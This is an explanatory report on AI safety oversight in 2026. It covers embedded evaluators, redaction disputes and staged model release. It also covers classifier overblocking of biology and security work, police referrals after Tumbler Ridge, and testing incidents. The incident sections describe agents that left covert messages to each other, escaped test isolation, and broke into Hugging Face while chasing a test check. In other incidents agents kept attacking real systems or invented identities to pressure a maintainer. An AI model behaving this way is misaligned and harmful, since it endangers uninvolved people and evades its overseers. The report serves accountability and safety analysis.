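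The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging restriction. Apollo's best argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks come from models a company uses before release. Under this rule, Transluce can examine at least one such model but cannot tell the public what it found. The committee can still act on the findings, but OpenAI's customers and everyone else exposed to the risk have to rely on a body within OpenAI's structure.

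Apollo works under a different restriction. It cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such a rule is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also gives the company some control over embarrassing testimony, because what employees know is often not written down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the project.

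Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

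OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme is valuable and that OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, though a six-week pilot may be a reasonable first step towards fulfilling it.

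### Three dismissals at OpenAI

How freely employees talk to evaluators also depends on the consequences they expect. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for its audit. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

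On 9 October OpenAI announced that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, including a number of violations. It did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to either METR or the Hugging Face incident.

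The researchers dispute this, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each one's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and he responded, "Talking to METR was my job."

Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

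In their letter, published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that the abruptness of the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, had made colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

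The public evidence does not settle who is right. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can use such a rule to get rid of someone who briefed the evaluator too frankly. Outsiders would need the investigation's findings or the messages themselves to tell which happened. OpenAI did not end its work with METR and has since signed a new agreement with it. Its evaluators' access is narrower than Altman promised, and Korbak has called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. However, nothing public shows that the dismissals caused the change.

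Whatever the real reason, an employee who reads Korbak's account may, out of fear, tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing any secrets by telling staff in writing exactly what they may share with evaluators and whom to ask when unsure.

### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the objection to judging these agreements by access alone. If an evaluator sees all of a company's records but publishes only a verdict, readers have to trust the evaluator much as they previously had to trust the company.

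In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Scientists have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should investigate the important questions as scientists would, and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

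Publication would also bring in scientists who have little to gain from faster development and would suffer if it went wrong. It would let people judge the evaluators too. If evaluators normally publish their methods and evidence, a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This argument is especially strong while companies choose and sometimes pay their own evaluators.

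The first benefit Cotra lists is more awkward for the companies. She wants each company to learn what the others do in enough detail to copy it, and says this happens mainly through what companies make public, because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing such details privately. But Anthropic and OpenAI told evaluators they were worried about rivals learning from them. A method for making a model more obedient may also make it a better product, so a company that explains the method gives away part of its advantage.

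Anthropic also says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A detailed description of a monitoring system, for instance, could help someone evade it. Anthropic's solution is to show the full information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Cotra accepts redactions for intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and she still thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard because the reader lacks most of the best evidence.

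### Redactions for security and redactions for commerce

When companies redact information, they often have both a security motive, to keep it from attackers who could use it, and a commercial one, to keep it from competitors, customers or investors. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that arguments arise because what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

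Security most clearly justifies keeping the details of a weakness secret until it is repaired, as in coordinated disclosure. METR's scrutiny of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, for example, led to fixes. Dangerous answers from a model without safeguards may have to stay secret for much longer.

A hacker would gain very little from information about research speed, such as how many people Anthropic employs on a project or how quickly its benchmark scores are rising, but rivals and investors would be very interested in it. Anthropic gives computing power and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. If the evidence it removed from METR's assessment was mostly of this kind, most of those redactions protected its business. A foreign government might also find the figures useful, which would be a national security reason to withhold them, but a company could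 say that about almost any trade secret.

Commercial redactions can still be worth accepting. Both companies are heading for stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more, and they would probably invite fewer evaluators if every assessment exposed valuable secrets. These agreements were voluntary, so what the law lets the companies keep secret is a separate matter. Access with some redactions is much better than no access, but the case for redaction gets weaker as the evidence bears more directly on a danger to the public. For example, how fast AI is improving AI is a commercial secret, but it is also one of the main things outsiders need to know.

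Evaluators can publish useful results without revealing business secrets. METR's figure of 1.9, for example, is a ratio, so it shows the change in speed but not the scores behind it. Commercial information also tends to lose its value within a year or two, as newer models replace old ones, so a company could often accept delayed publication instead of a permanent cut.

Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but readers cannot check that OpenAI follows this rule because they cannot see the redacted text. It would help if each redaction were labelled as made for security or commercial reasons, and if the evaluator could say publicly when it disagreed with a label. The labels would reveal nothing to an attacker, and a company that cut most of an evaluator's best evidence would have to admit how much of it was cut for commercial reasons.

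## Who should get powerful models, and how closely should users be watched?

After testing a powerful model, an AI company still has to decide who may use it. The decision is hardest when the model has a dual-use capability, one that helps both defenders and attackers. The clearest case is finding flaws in software, where a bank that wants to repair its website and a thief who wants to break into it can type the same request and get the same useful answer.

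### The race to fix what a model finds

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by April, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

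Once a model has found flaws in a piece of software, the owner has more left to do than an intruder, who needs only one flaw that still works. The owner has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, and those steps still depend on people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 serious. But of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had a fix, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

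Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of fixes odd and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's explanation for the small number was fair, since most software makers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing flaws. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't controlled, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain without some difference in the models' ability.

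### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives one group after another access to a model. This is meant to give the owner a head start.

| Who has the model | Who gains time | Who is left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The developer, which can test the model and build safeguards | Everyone else, and few of them know what the model can do |
| Vetted partners | Large software makers and the people who use their products | Organisations that nobody picked, including most small firms |
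| Verified professionals | Smaller security teams, and scientists with recognised employers | People who can't easily prove what they do, such as students and independent researchers |
| Everyone, usually with safeguards | Ordinary users, who get the model's other abilities | Anyone who has not yet installed the fixes |

Anthropic's partners at the second stage included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Starting with the biggest software makers is sensible because one fix from Microsoft protects a huge number of people. But this approach does much less for a hospital that runs old software from a firm that has since closed, and it gives large companies an advantage over smaller competitors.

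Simon Willison, a developer who has no part in the project, thought the restriction necessary. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he notes Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. As with secret weights, the delay helps only if defenders use the time before attackers get a similar model. The May figures suggest that defenders were working as fast as they could, but that progress was still fairly slow. Each new partner also creates another route for unauthorised access. The unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview in April did so through a contractor.

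### Three restrictions in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. When it announced the model on 7 April, it said it did not plan to release it generally, because people could use it to attack the many flaws that still existed. Only partner organisations got access. On 22 May the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it judged its new safeguards good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

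That was a quick change of mind, although Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. It had also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In over 1,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a prompt that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

The second restriction came from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that an export-control order arrived on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it turned the models off for everyone.

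Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a motive to play them down. The order cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, attackers could still get this help from other models after Fable 5 was taken offline.

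Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic complied throughout. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

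Before the first dispute was over, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to the model.

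OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to this kind of arrangement as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July. The thirteen days before it were long enough to test safeguards but far too short to repair much of the world's software.

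OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the order to Anthropic, but the difference is smaller than it looks. OpenAI knew that the government had just forced a rival's models offline, and refusing the request would have been a considerable risk. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for early government access, but an official list of approved customers went beyond that scheme. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators later asked the White House for its standards and questioned the basis for the order to Anthropic.

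### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Fable 5's public release depended on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic and OpenAI both call this safety, although the classifiers mainly target people who mean harm.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5, it made this range much wider than for any earlier model.

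At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to the older model. That figure includes requests that the classifier was right to stop, so it doesn't measure wrongful refusals. It also doesn't show whether the interruptions are concentrated in one group of users. If biologists account for 40 of every 1,000 sessions and the classifier interrupts all of them, the overall rate is only 4%, even though the model is useless for biology.

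Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By this later standard, most of the biology requests diverted before were fine. People could now ask about lab results or symptoms, but the classifier still caught questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

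Legitimate research can resemble the early steps towards a weapon. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell such research from weapons work.

Security workers faced similar obstacles. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found the safeguards too broad. The filter it added after the Amazon report flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company did not say how many more. OpenAI warned GPT-5.6 users that its safeguards might block legitimate security work or delay an answer while a second model reviewed the conversation.

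The evidence of benefits comes mostly from tests. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic found that the classifiers reduced Fable 5's scores on tests of hacking skill to about the level of the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the filters are restricting a capability that matters.

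Evidence from real use is weaker. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and people posing as law firms. But several of these users also used other tools, and nobody can count the frauds that refusals prevented.

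Strict filters are easiest to defend in biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic and irreversible. The cybersecurity filter that Anthropic added in June is much harder to defend. According to the company's own evidence, it blocked something that many weaker models would do anyway, and it caused extra interruptions for programmers. Its main achievement was probably to satisfy the government.

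### Identity checks and stored chats

A company that knows who its users are can block fewer of them. Since 6 October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models, with looser filters for those who qualify. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists, so a verified virologist can ask questions that the filter would block from an anonymous user.

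Identity checks let the company learn who is working on what, and they fail when someone steals or lends an approved account. But if Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities in June, it could have kept serving Americans, though it would have had to sort customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such controls.

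Companies also keep chats to catch misuse that a single request would not reveal. An attacker can split a forbidden task into twenty innocent-looking questions, and only someone who sees all twenty will notice. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers, including those who use the models through another company's cloud. It promises not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete nearly all of it afterwards. It also admits that it has lost goodwill with customers because of the policy.

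Storing chats creates a security risk, because thieves can steal them. Governments can also demand them. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 legal demands for the content of users' data and handed over some data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. It received another 224 demands for details such as names and payment records, and complied at least partly with 146. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but users have little control over whether the numbers grow.

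### When a company should call the police

Users have more at stake when a company reads chats for signs of violence, because it may send what it finds to the police. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it did this, and heise online reports in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it asked whether the company scanned every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems look for warning signs, and trained staff read the flagged conversation along with the user's other activity. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

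Human review is necessary because dangerous users are so rare that most flagged users are harmless. Suppose one user in a million is planning serious violence, and a filter flags 99% of them but also 0.1% of everybody else. Among 100 million users, it will flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Sending every flag to the police would overwhelm them and frighten many harmless users, such as novelists. But reviewers get overwhelmed too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

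Reporting dangerous users to the police can work. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

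### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The attack killed eight people and wounded 27, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Eleven days later Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

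OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had considered referring it to the police but decided that it did not show "credible and imminent planning". Despite the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and gave it to the police.

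The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) acknowledged in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI did not contact them until after the attack. OpenAI happened to meet with provincial officials the day after the attack. SeekYourSounds reports that the province complained that the company did not mention the shooter's account at that meeting and asked for an RCMP contact only the following day.

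OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it considers a threat imminent, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter. It also tightened what ChatGPT will reveal about past mass attacks and planned to let the chatbot end chats in which a user fixates on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

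British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, arguing that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Nobody can be sure of that, because a call would have helped only if the police had found grounds to act eight months before the attack. The province describes the shooter's messages as explicit threats, but OpenAI does not. Outsiders can't judge which description is right because OpenAI has refused to give the province the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

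The privacy objection to reporting more users to the police is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. OpenAI has argued that a police visit can distress the user. If people expect one, those who most need to talk may stop, and then neither the chatbot nor the company can steer them towards help. The Germanwings crash showed the same problem with pilots, who may not confide in their doctors if they fear being reported. A company is also a poor judge of danger, since it sees only what users type and knows little else about them.

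Those who put safety first can reply that OpenAI was already reading the chats. It had identified the account, had a person review it and thought it alarming enough to close. By then the user had lost most of their privacy, and the public had gained almost nothing, because banning someone from a chatbot does not make them less dangerous. This is a strong reply in cases as serious as Tumbler Ridge appears to have been, but it does not justify reporting every dark conversation. Milder steps are possible in less serious cases. In some cases of acute distress, OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact.

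It is impossible to tell from the number alone whether 200 referrals a quarter, or about two a day, is too many or too few. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. They would be far more useful if they gave the number of accounts that staff reviewed, how many referrals the police found to be serious, and how many were false alarms, none of which would expose anyone's conversations.

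### Models that stay inside the company

Models that never get past the first stage of release can also do damage, as Apollo argued in its case for embedded evaluators. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made the same point earlier, and Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses. The internal use that worries people most is having one model help build the next.

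Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a stronger one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2 December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that the model must also be available to the public for at least 90 days first. The public version could have safeguards, and might even refuse to do advanced AI research. Under this rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for its own research only after Fable 5 had been public for at least 90 days.

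Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen otherwise. Releasing a model takes work on filters, legal questions and features that the company's researchers don't need, which slows work on the next model. A company that expects to earn far more by getting to superintelligence first has little reason to release one. With a public version, millions of users would notice faults that a few hundred employees miss, and voters and governments would know roughly how capable the models had become.

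The obvious objection is that if the best internal models could help someone build a biological weapon, and a determined attacker could get past any safeguard, then forcing companies to release them could cause the disaster that staged release is supposed to prevent. Patel replies that a company with safeguards that weak should not let the model build its successor either. In his view, the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

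This is persuasive about monitoring, but public release and internal use raise problems that only partly overlap. A public model has to withstand strangers who try to misuse it, which is a security problem, while a model that works on its successor has to behave well for the few people in charge of it, which is mainly a safety problem. An honest and obedient model could be fairly safe in the laboratory and still dangerous in public, because it does what people ask. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so Patel's rule would mean either a risky release or a long halt for a model like this.

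The safeguards would also hide some of what Patel wants the public to see. Fable 5 routes most dangerous requests to an older model, so its users learn little about the newer model's abilities in those areas. If the public version refused to do AI research, nobody outside would see how it behaves at the task the rule is about. Ordinary use would still reveal general faults such as dishonesty. A milder rule could let the 90 days run while vetted outsiders test the model without its safeguards. This would reveal more about the dangerous abilities and put fewer people at risk, but everyone else would have to rely on what the testers were allowed to publish.

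## Can safety testing itself create security risks?

Testing a model without its safeguards can also be dangerous, no matter who does it. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

Security staff usually want to run an unfamiliar program in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with few tools and someone watching. But people who measure what a model can do often want it to run for long periods without filters or supervision, using real tools and internet access.

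### Why testers want risky conditions

Testers switch off a model's filters because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason for running hacking tests without the classifiers that protect its public models. Such tests are realistic for a criminal with a stolen copy, but they are a poor guide to how the product behaves for an ordinary customer. OpenAI later found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to break into the systems around them when they had the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT.

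Internet access matters for similar reasons. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents had to download tools. Without those tools, an agent might fail a task it could easily do outside the test.

Testers also want many long runs, because the worst behaviour can be rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into an outside organisation's systems. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 full runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, and nobody has enough staff to watch 23,500.

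### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

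Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Its agents reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 and 12 July, and over the following days ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other online services.

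The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of passing that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

For Hugging Face this was a security breach. For OpenAI it was a safety failure, since nobody there had intended an attack.

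OpenAI deliberately left the classifiers off, and it had a reason to, since a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a hacking test. It has no comparable excuse for the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only raises an alarm need not affect the result. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. By its own estimate, the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that the company could have made the test much safer without making it less realistic.

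After safeguards on commercial models hindered the defenders during this attack, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against such safeguards, but it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers.

### Tests with the internet left on

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude was told that the test machines had no internet access and was asked to break into a fictional company's network. When it came across real systems, it generally took them for part of the exercise.

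In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

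Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of the open connection, but in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system and kept going. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model did stop, but rightly warns against concluding much from three cases.

AISI, by contrast, chose to allow internet access. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. The volunteer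 refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A Meta model still in development hacked an outside system during testing after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

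Most of these incidents are weak evidence that realism and containment conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic had both designed their tests to run without open internet access, so they could have contained the agents better without giving up any realism they wanted. AISI did face a trade-off. It learned something important because its agent could reach real people, but this put those people at risk without their consent.

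### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone there knew who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and the company announced its link to the attack within about a day of discovering it. But in late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behavior was, and the tests resumed.

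OpenAI was much less open about an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. The company then promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

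| Incident | When it began | Who noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face that week, then OpenAI on 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude at three organisations | April, in the earliest case | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Agents in AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Some OpenAI employees, and later outside researchers | 4 September, from the researchers |

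The date for AISI comes from Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure in July helped safety elsewhere considerably by prompting Anthropic to check its old test records. Anthropic started two days later and had found all three of its incidents by the following day. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might not have learned until much later that someone had their credentials.

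The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would not necessarily have required such an announcement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report certain serious events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". These incidents happened during such testing.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the latest models meant for release. The reasons included Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own risk scale. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the pause.

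During the shutdown, OpenAI separated its research systems from the internet and from each other, and extended its monitoring. If monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it checks. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first, which suggests that the shutdown had interrupted some of that research too.

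These measures soon failed. On 20 September, an agent doing a search task sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the repair.

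Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the escape was the first OpenAI had reported since its August improvements. OpenAI had already acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and others in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety arguments before they continue training a leading model. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make those arguments as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

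### What isolation costs

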